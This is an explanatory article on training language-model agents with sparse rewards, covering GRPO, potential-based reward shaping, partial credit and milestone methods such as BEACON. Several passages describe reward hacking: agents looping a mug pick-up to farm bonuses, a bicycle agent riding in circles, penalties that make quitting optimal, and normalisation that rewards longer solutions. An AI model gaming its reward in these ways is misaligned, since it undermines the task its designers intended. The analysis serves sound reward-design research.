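# Subgoal Checkpoint Rewards and Process Reward Models for Training Agents with Sparse Rewards

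## Why is it hard to learn from a reward that comes only at the end?

Subgoal checkpoint rewards and process reward models give an AI system feedback before it reaches the end of a long task. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Here the program is usually a language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, or an agent, which is a language model that also runs commands, opens web pages or edits files. In the simplest setup, a checker gives a reward of 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result. It takes little effort to compute and works well for an agent that already succeeds sometimes, but an agent that never succeeds gets 0 every time and has nothing to learn from.

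### The vocabulary, through one chore

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a simulated home that an agent explores by typing short commands. The agent might be told to heat a mug and put it on the table. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) lists the steps of a nearly identical task: find a mug, pick it up, go to a microwave, heat the mug, find the right place for it and move it there.

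The state is the situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, what it holds and whether the mug is hot. An action is one command, such as "go to microwave 1". A policy assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and training changes it by changing its weights, the numbers inside the model. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. These terms also apply to a model that writes out mathematics. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the problem plus the text so far, and the action as the next token.

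The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. An agent that wanders past the fridge on its way to the table therefore earns slightly less than one that goes straight there.

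The last term is advantage, which is how much better an action or a trajectory did than a baseline. Suppose the agent completes the chore in 40% of attempts when it is standing at the microwave with the mug, and in 60% once it has opened the door. Ignoring the discount, opening the door has an advantage of 0.2.

In ALFWorld, an agent gets no reward for intermediate steps such as opening a door. *Multi²* (2026) describes success in this environment as completing the full instruction, so the reward is sparse, meaning it is zero until the task ends and often zero then too. *ECOS* (2026) includes two attempts at heating a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. One agent found the mug, heated it, moved it to the machine and received a reward of 10 on that final move. Another found no mug and heated a cup. Under a success-only reward, the second attempt receives the same zero as one in which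 the agent never moved.

### How a reward changes a policy

Most training of this kind uses policy-gradient methods, which repeat four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task several times with its current policy.
2. A verifier scores the attempts. The verifier is whatever decides that a condition holds: a program, a proof checker or a model acting as judge.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline from what each attempt earned, which gives an advantage for every action.
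4. It adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so.

In symbols, the direction of the adjustment is the average, over all the actions in the batch, of

A_t × ∇ log π(a_t | s_t).

The right-hand factor is the change in the weights that would make action a_t more probable in state s_t. The advantage A_t scales that change and sets its sign. When the advantage is zero, the action contributes nothing to the policy update.

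*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Its main device is a clip that removes any further benefit from changing an action's probability once it has moved more than about 20% from its value under the old policy in the favoured direction. Without a limit of this kind, several updates on the same data can ruin a policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without a limit averaged −0.39.

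PPO usually takes its baseline from a critic, a learned model that predicts future reward from a state. In the simplest form, the advantage of an action is

r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V is the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.2 when the agent enters the kitchen and 0.5 once it holds the mug, picking up the mug earns an advantage of about 0.3, although no reward has arrived yet. So a good critic already does much of what the remedies below are for. The trouble is that it learns its predictions from the same final rewards. Before the first success, the correct prediction is zero everywhere, and the 0.3 never appears.

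Critics are also expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the alternative now common for reasoning models, points out that the critic is typically about as large as the model in training. It adds that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, drops the critic. The model makes several attempts at the same task (64 per question in that work), and their average reward serves as the baseline:

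A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

GRPO stays close to PPO, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes it as PPO with a different advantage function. GRPO gives every token in attempt i the same advantage, A_i. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, each of its tokens gets +2.65 and each token in the seven failures gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

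### A task of ten stages

Suppose a task has ten consecutive stages, the agent has an independent 50% chance of passing each one, and any failure ends the attempt. The agent completes the task with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1023/1024)^8, or about 0.8%. Under an outcome reward, more than 99% of groups therefore give the agent nothing to learn from, and it needs about a thousand attempts on average to get one informative group.

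At the first stage, the eight attempts in a group all pass or all fail with probability 2 × (1/2)^8, or 1 in 128. In the other 99% of groups, some attempts pass and some fail, a difference that GRPO could use to update the model, but the outcome reward discards this information. Some training recipes, such as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keep only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt, a filter that would remove 99.2% of the groups here. In practice, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* that 39–47% of the attempts in a GRPO run on ALFWorld were partial successes that received zero reward.

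The difficulty depends heavily on the agent's initial skill. If the pass rate per stage rises from 50% to 90%, the probability of full success is 35%, and about 97% of groups contain at least one full success. Clay and colleagues saw a similar threshold when they trained language models to produce one film quotation, with a reward only for the whole line. A model that produced the line 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.48% reached 10%, one that started at 0.31% reached 0.71%, and one that never produced the line before training stayed at zero.

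Even when an attempt succeeds, the agent faces the other half of the problem, credit assignment, which means working out which actions in a trajectory caused its success or failure. In the group with one success, about half of the seven failed attempts passed the first stage, and GRPO lowers the probability of those correct first moves along with everything that followed. On average, the update still favors correct first moves. They receive an advantage of +2.65 once and −0.38 about three and a half times, a net gain of roughly 1.3, while wrong first moves receive only negative advantages. But the signal for any single action also depends on chance in the nine other stages, and it takes many groups to average out that noise.

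Real trajectories make this worse because they are long. Agent tasks take from ten to more than a hundred turns, each with a model response and a reaction from the environment, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. In one setup for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. One wrong tool call at turn 3 can make such an attempt fail, and the dozens of correct actions after it then receive the same penalty.

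### Checking subgoals and scoring steps

One remedy is to pay the agent for getting part of the way. A subgoal checkpoint is an intermediate condition of the task that a verifier can test, and a checkpoint reward is a reward for reaching one. If the task is to download some data, clean it and save a summary, a one-line program can check whether the summary file exists and pay 0.1 when it does. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, wrote checks of this sort to grade agents in a simulated software firm. For one programming task, simple Python functions test whether the agent has copied the code repository, built the program and started the server. The computer already holds the answer to each of these questions, so the check costs next to nothing. (Whether the summary file contains the right summary is a harder question.)

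A written solution offers fewer such facts. Consider these five lines:

1. 2(x + 3) − 4 = 10
2. 2x + 6 − 4 = 10
3. 2x + 2 = 10
4. 2x = 12
5. x = 6

The answer should be 4, so an outcome reward gives the whole attempt 0, even though the first three lines are correct. A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that scores the individual steps of a solution or trajectory. A good one would score lines 1 to 3 near 1 and line 4 near 0. Line 5 follows correctly from a false line, so its score depends on what the scores are meant to measure. Ordinary software could find the mistake in algebra this simple, but a learned model becomes useful when the steps are sentences of argument.

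*DeepSeekMath* also shows how to use step scores in GRPO. The training program normalises the scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps. Line 4 therefore gets no credit for lines 1 to 3, but a low score for line 4 still lowers the totals for lines 1 to 3, so credit assignment is better but not exact.

Clay and colleagues measured how much credit for intermediate results can help in a deliberately favourable case. They trained a model on a single competition problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Before training, the model solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward for the final answer alone raised the success rate to 10.2%. Training with a language model as judge, which gave credit for any of five intermediate results, raised it to 92.2%. The researchers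 knew the solution and built the judge around it, and they tested the model on the same problem it had trained on. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sparse reward was the obstacle for this model, but weak evidence about PRMs in general, which have to score solutions to new problems.

### What "dense" can mean

Researchers use "dense", the opposite of "sparse", to describe two kinds of reward. In the first, the agent receives rewards during the attempt, when it reaches a checkpoint or finishes a step. In the second, the agent receives a single reward at the end, but that reward can take many values instead of two.

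Partial credit follows the latter arrangement, with a final score that rises with the number of checkpoints met. In Shridhar and colleagues' task of putting a hot potato on the countertop, an agent that puts a cold potato there earns a third of the credit because it has met one of three conditions. Xu and colleagues give half the share of checkpoint points earned, plus another half only for full completion, so an agent with three points out of four gets 0.375 and one that completes the task gets 1. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, checks the final state of the machine against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The best agent in its first tests completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. These scores are all for evaluating agents, though the same formulas could serve as training rewards.

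Partial credit mostly solves the sparsity problem. In the ten-stage task, if each attempt is scored by the number of stages it passes, the scores in a group of eight are not all equal 99.6% of the time. Partial credit helps much less with credit assignment. An attempt that passes four stages and makes a mistake at the fifth still beats the group average of about one stage, so GRPO gives every token in it a positive advantage, including the tokens where the mistake occurs. Rewards given during the attempt add the missing information about timing, but this helps only if the training method uses it. Plain GRPO sums each attempt's rewards and compares the totals, so using checkpoint rewards with it is equivalent to giving partial credit.

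The edit-distance reward that Clay and colleagues tried on the film quotation is also a finer final score, although they call it dense. It measures how many characters separate the model's text from the target. With this reward, the model that had stalled at 10% reached nearly 50%. But a model that had practised the quotation beforehand produced the exact line less often than with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because near misses scored almost as high.

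### Two questions for every method

A program can detect progress by checking whether a file exists on disk. A PRM instead predicts whether the agent made progress, and its mistakes become part of the reward. Many systems combine program checks with model judgments. In *OSWorld 2.0*, programs do most of the checking, and model judges account for 11.5% of the total score.

An added reward can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a hot mug on the table and an extra 0.2 each time it picks the mug up. Doing the chore directly earns it 1.2, but picking the mug up and putting it down seven times earns it 1.4 and leaves the mug cold. This added reward lacks policy invariance, the property of leaving the set of best policies unchanged. Even a perfect verifier would not prevent this problem, because the agent really did pick up the mug seven times.

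## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

The pick-up bonus in the mug example fails because the agent can collect it repeatedly without ever losing any reward. One repair is to subtract reward when the agent puts the mug down. Reward shaping means adding rewards to a task's original ones to speed up learning. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which forms of shaping leave the best policy unchanged in every task.

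Their method starts from a potential, a function Φ that gives every state a score. The designer is free to choose it: a guess at the distance to the goal will do, or a count of subgoals reached. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the added reward is the discounted change in the score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that, for any potential used in this formula, a policy is best with the added reward if and only if it is best without it. They also proved that no other form of added reward has this property in every task.

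### The mug with a potential

Suppose γ is 0.9, and the potential is 0.3 while the agent holds the mug and 0 otherwise. Picking up the mug earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = +0.27, and dropping it earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.30. If the agent drops the mug on the next step, that penalty discounted back to the pick-up is 0.9 × (−0.30) = −0.27. The loop of picking up and dropping therefore sums to zero, however often the agent repeats it.

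Compare a flat bonus of 0.3 for every pick-up and another 0.3 when the mug becomes hot. An agent that picks the mug up at step 0, heats it at step 2 and places it on the table at step 4, for the task's own reward of 1, earns

0.3 + 0.9² × 0.3 + 0.9⁴ × 1 ≈ 1.20.

An agent that picks the mug up at step 0, drops it at step 1 and carries on like this forever earns

0.3 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58.

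The agent earns more reward by repeating the loop forever than by doing the chore. An agent riding a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles for much the same reason. Even with a step limit, the best policy still repeats the loop with the mug until there is just enough time left to do the chore.

Under the potential, the added rewards for an agent that does the chore directly, and keeps hold of the mug while heating it, are these:

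| Step | Action | Added reward | Discounted to step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pick up the mug | +0.270 | +0.270 |
| 1 | Carry it to the microwave | −0.030 | −0.027 |
| 2 | Heat it | −0.030 | −0.024 |
| 3 | Carry it to the table | −0.030 | −0.022 |
| 4 | Place it on the table | −0.300 | −0.197 |

The right-hand column sums to zero. Finishing is therefore worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, the same as without the added reward, and looping is worth nothing.

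### Why the middle terms cancel

Take any trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last terms remain. The starting score Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. If the task never ends, the last term γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task does end, the designer has to set the final potential to zero. In both cases, the shaped return of every trajectory is its original return minus the same constant, Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same.

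The same sum, started from any state along the way, gives a stronger statement. Write V(s) for the expected return from state s under some policy, and Q(s, a) for the expected return if the agent first takes action a there and then follows the policy. With shaping, these become

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Both hold for every policy. Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best in the shaped task also falls 0.05 short in the original. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

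Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the potential, leaving Q′ − V′ = Q − V. The exact advantage of every action is therefore the same with or without shaping. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) include this consequence and trace the core result to work by Porteus in 1975. Shaping would have no effect on a policy-gradient program that could compute advantages exactly, so it affects a learner only through errors in that learner's estimates.

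### What the other half of the theorem claims

An added reward must have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for some potential Φ, to guarantee that the best policy stays the same in every task. A task here means a set of rules for how actions change states, together with an original reward. An added reward without this form makes a worse policy look best in at least one task, though not necessarily in all of them, because it gives different totals on different routes between the same two states. If it adds 0.2 more on one route than on another, and the task's original rewards favour the other route by 0.1, the worse route will look better.

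A bonus that breaks the formula doesn't necessarily change the best policy in a particular task. If we cut the flat bonuses in the mug example from 0.3 to 0.1, finishing the chore is worth about 0.84 and the endless loop about 0.53, so the best policy is unchanged. But if the table is further away, so that the agent places the mug at step 20 instead of step 4, finishing is worth only about 0.30 with these smaller bonuses, and the loop is better again. With the potential, finishing is the best policy in both homes, and nobody has to measure the distance to the table.

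The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also includes the qualification that other changes may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later described the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, which is larger than potential-based shaping. In practice, a designer who knows the task well can often use a plain bonus safely. Potential-based shaping is for designers who don't know where an agent could loop to collect a bonus repeatedly, which includes nearly everyone working in an environment as open as a web browser.

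### The end of the episode

People most often miss the condition on the final potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two doors. From a state with potential 0, one door leads to a final state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the other leads to a final state with reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the first door returns 1,000γ and the second returns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the door with no task reward for any γ above about 0.1. The added rewards follow the formula exactly, but the term γ^N Φ(s_N) depends on where the agent ends up, and here it outweighs the task reward.

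Setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops removes the term. This applies to every final state, including whichever state the agent is in when it runs out of steps. If an agent receives 0.1 for each of three checkpoints and then hits a limit of 100 turns, it receives an added reward of −0.3 on the last turn. The same state keeps its ordinary potential in attempts that pass through it and continue. Grześ explains that a rising potential produces positive rewards along the way, and the drop to zero at the end cancels them.

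This condition applies even to a small penalty per step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential, except at terminal states. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 0.01 per step corresponds to a potential of 0.1 everywhere, and the formula would then require a further adjustment on the final step. Without that adjustment, the penalty favours short episodes. An agent with a 5% chance of success on its tenth step gains about 0.02 on average from trying but loses about 0.065 to penalties, so if it can give up, its best policy is now to do so immediately.

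The shaping formula must also use the same discount as the learner. If the formula uses γ = 1 while the learner discounts at 0.9, picking up the mug adds 0.30 and dropping it on the next step subtracts only 0.27 after discounting, so each round of the loop yields a net reward of 0.03.

### Potentials that change and potentials with a memory

The original proof assumed a fixed potential. That rules out most of the interesting cases today, since a learned model of progress changes while the agent trains. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that vary over time:

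F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in each state. The sum still telescopes, because the score that the agent gives up on leaving a state is the very score it received on arriving. The potential need not settle down. To demonstrate the result, Devlin and Kudenko used potentials that they drew at random and that never stabilised.

A program can miscalculate the shaping reward if the potential changes during training. Suppose (with γ = 1) the agent gains 0.5 for picking up the mug, and an update then lowers the potential of holding it to 0.3. If the agent drops the mug, a program that looks up only the current potential subtracts 0.3, leaving a net reward of 0.2. A similar problem arises for learners that reuse stored experience from earlier in training. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller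 and Kudenko (2026) handle it by recomputing every stored shaping reward after each update, so that both potentials in the reward come from the same version.

Subgoals raise a different difficulty, because the value of having reached one lies in the past. Ng and colleagues tested a grid in which the agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, at a cost of 1 per step. Their potential was an estimate of the cost still to come,

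Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5,

where n is the number of subgoals reached so far and t a rough count of the steps needed to walk straight to the goal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. This works because Ng and colleagues included the flags already collected in the state. A potential that looked only at the agent's position could not tell an agent on its way to the third flag from one that had skipped the first two.

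Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the idea by letting the potential depend on the whole history h of visited states. Theirs is Φ(h) = η × c(h), where c counts the subgoals reached in order and η sets the size of each step. The telescoping argument goes through unchanged with histories in place of states. (Their proof assumes a trajectory without end, so a task that stops at a goal still needs Grześ's condition.)

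This potential closely resembles an ordinary checkpoint reward. With γ = 1, a program that gives η only the first time the agent reaches each subgoal adds the same rewards as Okudo and Yamada's potential until the last step. At that step, the potential-based method subtracts the total it has added. Without that subtraction, rewarding each checkpoint once still prevents the pick-and-drop loop, but it does not guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged.

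### How much faster does the agent learn?

The theorem contains no promise about speed. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what the added reward really supplies. He considered Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects an entry after every step. One learner receives shaping rewards. A second receives none, but its table starts out with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts at every step. If the learners choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all do, they also behave identically. Shaping with a fixed potential is thus a way of giving the learner better first guesses. (The equivalence fails for potentials that change during training, as Devlin and Kudenko proved, because a first guess cannot contain later revisions.)

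Poor initial value estimates can also slow learning. Wiewiora notes that in goal-reaching tasks, a learner whose initial estimates are below the true values may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal for the first time.

Okudo and Yamada compared two potentials that both leave the best policy unchanged but had very different effects on learning. One was their history-based potential, and the other was a naive one that is positive only while the agent stands on a subgoal. The agent moved through a simulated floor of four rooms joined by doorways, and ten people with no expertise in subgoals supplied two subgoals each, often in the doorways. With the history-based potential, the agent reached routes under 50 steps after 36 episodes on average, compared with 54 without shaping, although that difference was not statistically significant. With the naive potential,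 it took 376 episodes, and routes at the end of training still averaged 552 steps, compared with 25 without shaping. Under the naive potential, the agent loses its reward as soon as it steps out of the doorway, so the right move looks as bad as the wrong ones.

Choosing subgoals well mattered more in a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to grasp a box and move it. Reaching a 60% success rate took 75 rounds of training with subgoals chosen by people, 110 with no shaping and 175 with random subgoals. Learning also depended on the size of η, which worked best at a hundredth of the goal reward in both navigation tasks. Setting η equal to the goal reward made learning in the four rooms worse.

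Even with a perfect potential, an agent can fail to learn if its initial Q-values are poorly chosen. In a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko (2025) set Φ to the true value of every state under the best policy, so each optimal action earns exactly zero and every other action earns less. Agents whose initial Q-values were all 1 or all −1 still did not converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. Starting at −1, whichever poor action the agent tries first looks better than the rest, so it keeps choosing that one. An initial value of 0.01 gave the steadiest learning.

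They also identified a limit caused by discounting. When the potential is positive, an action that improves it by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative reward, which is why each step of carrying the mug in the right direction earns −0.03. A potential that rises in small increments can therefore discourage slow progress, and the effect grows with the potential.

At least one theoretical result limits how much shaping can help. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) studies tasks that run forever and are scored by average reward. It defines the worst-case expected cost of getting from one state to another, which appears in known bounds on how much reward certain learners lose while exploring. In a large class of these tasks, shaping can raise or lower this cost by at most a factor of two.

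In the 2026 work, Müller and Kudenko had a small vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, compare pairs of camera images and pick the one closer to the goal. They fitted a potential to its answers, set it to zero at terminal states and capped it at 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. They argue that labelling errors can then only reduce the speedup and do not risk a worse learned policy. They are right that such errors cannot change which policy is best, and the formula's main attraction is that it allows a mediocre judge of progress to be used without redefining the task. But their claim is too strong for a training run of fixed length. The doorway potential was also harmless in theory, yet it left the agent wandering for 552 steps.

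### What reaches a language model

Training for language models usually sets γ to 1. If the potential is zero at the end, the shaping rewards in each attempt telescope to −Φ(s₀), where the starting state s₀ is the task prompt. All attempts in a GRPO group share that prompt, so shaping shifts each attempt's total reward and the group average by the same amount, leaving the advantages unchanged.

In the ten-stage task, suppose the potential is 0.1 times the number of stages passed. An attempt that fails at the fifth stage receives 0.1 four times and loses 0.4 at the end, so its total reward is zero, the same as for an attempt that fails immediately. Potential-based shaping therefore adds no signal for a method that scores whole trajectories, and the 99% of groups without a success remain as uninformative as before.

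Some methods instead credit each action only with the rewards that come after it, its Monte Carlo return. Summing the shaping rewards from step t onwards gives −Φ(s_t), so the return becomes

G′_t = G_t − Φ(s_t).

That is the original return minus a baseline, a number that depends on the state but not on the action. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged because the baseline multiplies ∇ log π(a | s). The average of ∇ log π(a | s) over the policy's own choices is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. A good potential makes the updates less noisy, as a good critic would, but it provides no information about a task in which the agent never succeeds. At the second of the ten stages, for example, an agent that will eventually fail receives −0.1 whether it makes the right move or the wrong one.

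A critic changes the picture, at least for a while. The one-step advantage with shaping is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV′(s′) − V′(s).

An untrained critic predicts roughly zero everywhere, so passing a stage gives an advantage of +0.1 long before the agent first succeeds. This is another form of Wiewiora's head start. But the critic then learns to predict the shaped returns, and for an agent that still never succeeds, the correct prediction is V′ = −Φ. With that prediction, all the potential terms in the advantage formula cancel, so the shaping no longer guides an agent that hasn't succeeded by the time the critic is accurate.

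Common engineering steps can also break the cancellation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalisation, stored experience and learned critics among the parts of modern training systems that put conditions on the guarantee. As an example of normalisation, suppose the potential is an estimated chance of success, equal to 0.5 at the prompt. The shaping rewards in each attempt then sum to −0.5. If the attempts in a group average ten steps, the mean step reward is −0.05. Subtracting this mean from every step, as *DeepSeekMath* does with its step scores, in effect adds 0.05 per step. A twelve-step solution now totals +0.1 and an eight-step solution −0.1, before any rescaling, so the model learns to write longer solutions. A potential that starts at zero avoids this.

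Step credits that sum to zero over an attempt can still change a policy when training applies them to individual tokens without first summing them from each token onwards. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such credits on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They cut each mathematical solution into six segments and estimated the chance of success at each cut by having the model finish the solution several times from there. Each segment's credit was the change in that chance, which is the shaping formula with γ = 1. They centred the credits to average zero within each solution and added them to the GRPO advantage.

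When the credits had a weight of up to 1, accuracy stayed within three percentage points of plain GRPO after the same number of updates, but with a weight of 5 it ended 12.4 points lower. In the high-weight runs that Singh and colleagues probed, the part of the update that only step-level credit can supply stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of the direction of improvement, yet the policy moved much further from its starting point and became more random. They suggest that training over-optimised the credit, though they did not isolate the cause. A theorem about which policy is best does not cover how a few dozen large updates change a neural network.

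### Partial credit keeps the final potential

Trajectory-level training can learn from checkpoints if the designer doesn't subtract the final potential, Φ(s_N), at the end of an attempt. The total reward is then the outcome plus Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), which is the outcome plus partial credit if the potential counts checkpoints from zero. A score for the share of software tests passed has the same structure. The checkpoint signal comes entirely from Φ(s_N), the term that Grześ showed can change the best policy. Partial credit therefore affects a method like GRPO because it gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, while a potential-based reward that keeps the full guarantee has no effect.

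A policy that always completes the task and meets every checkpoint earns the maximum reward with or without partial credit, so it remains best. If the agent has no such policy, partial credit can change which policy is best. For example, *TheAgentCompany* bases half the score on checkpoints and half on completion. Suppose one policy finishes the task 30% of the time and otherwise meets no checkpoints, while a cautious policy never finishes but always meets three checkpoints out of four. The outcome reward favours the first policy by 0.30 to 0, but the partial score favours the second by 0.375 to 0.30.

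A smaller weight on the checkpoints restores the right order here. If the checkpoint share counts for w and completion for 1 − w, the cautious approach earns 0.75w, so the first approach scores higher whenever w is below 0.4. But if the first approach succeeds only 3% of the time, w has to be below 0.04. Designers add partial credit because success is rare, but the rarer success is, the less partial credit it takes to make the cautious approach score higher.

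## What do subgoals that a program can check add to training?

Checkpoint rewards that help an agent before its first success are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. How much they help depends on the checks. Each check has to detect real progress, and it has to use very little compute because a training run can include tens of thousands of attempts.

### What makes a subgoal cheap to check

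A good checkpoint subgoal leaves a trace in the environment's state that a program can read, and the task requires that subgoal whatever route the agent takes.

Holding the mug meets all three conditions. The simulator reports the pick-up in its reply, a text search finds the report, and every successful attempt at the chore includes the pick-up. Making a plan is useful but leaves no trace outside the model. A well-argued summary leaves a file, but a simple program can't check whether the argument is good. Opening the fridge leaves a trace that a program can read, but if the mug is on the counter, rewarding this step trains the agent to open the fridge needlessly.

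Because of the third condition, designers usually check results instead of commands. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) generated tasks for agents that type commands in a terminal. After the agent stops, their verifier inspects the state of the machine, so any sequence of commands that produces the right result earns credit.

A program also applies its conditions literally. One benchmark task is to write a single file that works as both a Python and a C program, and the task includes a compile command that writes a second file into the same folder. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two attempts that both got the program right. The verifier required the folder to contain only the requested file, so the attempt that deleted the compiled program scored 1 and the one that left it there scored 0.

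### Comparing attempts that reached the same milestone

BEACON (Wang et al., May 2026) uses checkpoints, which the paper calls milestones, to decide which actions to compare with each other. In ALFWorld, its detector searches the environment's replies for events such as picking up or heating an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it looks for page changes that bring the agent closer to the target product. ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, already reports its subgoals, so the detector just reads them.

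The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and the training program cuts each attempt wherever it reached a milestone. An attempt with K milestones has K segments that end in one, plus whatever came after the last. If segment k ends with a milestone at step t_k, the action at step t in that segment earns

r_t = R × γ^(t_k − t),

where R is the milestone reward and γ is 0.95. The action that reaches the milestone earns the full R, and earlier actions earn a little less the further away they are. Actions after the last milestone earn 0.

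The program then computes a baseline b_k for each milestone. It takes the average reward per step in segment k for each attempt that reached milestone k, and averages those figures. An action's total advantage is

A = A_traj + λ × (r_t − b_k),

where A_traj is the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt and λ is 1.

Suppose R is 1, and two attempts pick up the mug, one in two steps and the other in six. The baseline is about 0.93. The two steps of the quick attempt get segment advantages of +0.02 and +0.07. The six steps of the slow one get −0.16, −0.11, −0.07, −0.03, +0.02 and +0.07, which penal
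ises the early wandering and rewards the final approach. If the agent later drops the mug and fails in the slow attempt, these six values stay the same. This assumes that what happens after a milestone depends on the situation there, not on how the agent reached it. The assumption is only approximately true if, for example, a slow start leaves too few steps to finish.

Wang and colleagues designed BEACON after examining the GRPO run mentioned earlier, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model received no reward for its many partial successes on ALFWorld. Its full success rate stayed below 27%. Among actions that several attempts had taken in the same state, more than 40% at the peak received a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another. After these opposing signals cancelled, less than 20% of the total signal remained.

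The table gives success rates for the same small model after training, in percent.

| Environment | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, all tasks | 72.8 | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| ALFWorld, long tasks | 53.5 | 79.5 | 92.9 |
| WebShop | 56.8 | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1 | 25.8 | 45.3 |

GiGPO is the more informative comparison because it compares actions taken from states that recur across attempts, without using milestones. On ALFWorld, GiGPO scores 13.3 points higher than GRPO and BEACON scores 18.6 points higher, so milestones account for at most about five points of BEACON's gain. They matter far more in ScienceWorld, where the environment supplies the subgoals. The long-task result on ALFWorld probably covers only one of its six task types, which requires moving two objects, because every method's long-task score is identical to its score on that type.

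Wang and colleagues then removed or altered parts of the method:

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| Half of the milestones dropped | 82.8 | 68.3 |
| Five random positions used as milestones | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| Reward only for the action that reaches the milestone (γ = 0) | 81.2 | 62.1 |
| Equal reward for every action in the segment (γ = 1) | 71.8 | 64.1 |
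| No segment term, which leaves GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| No whole-trajectory term | 23.4 | 67.9 |

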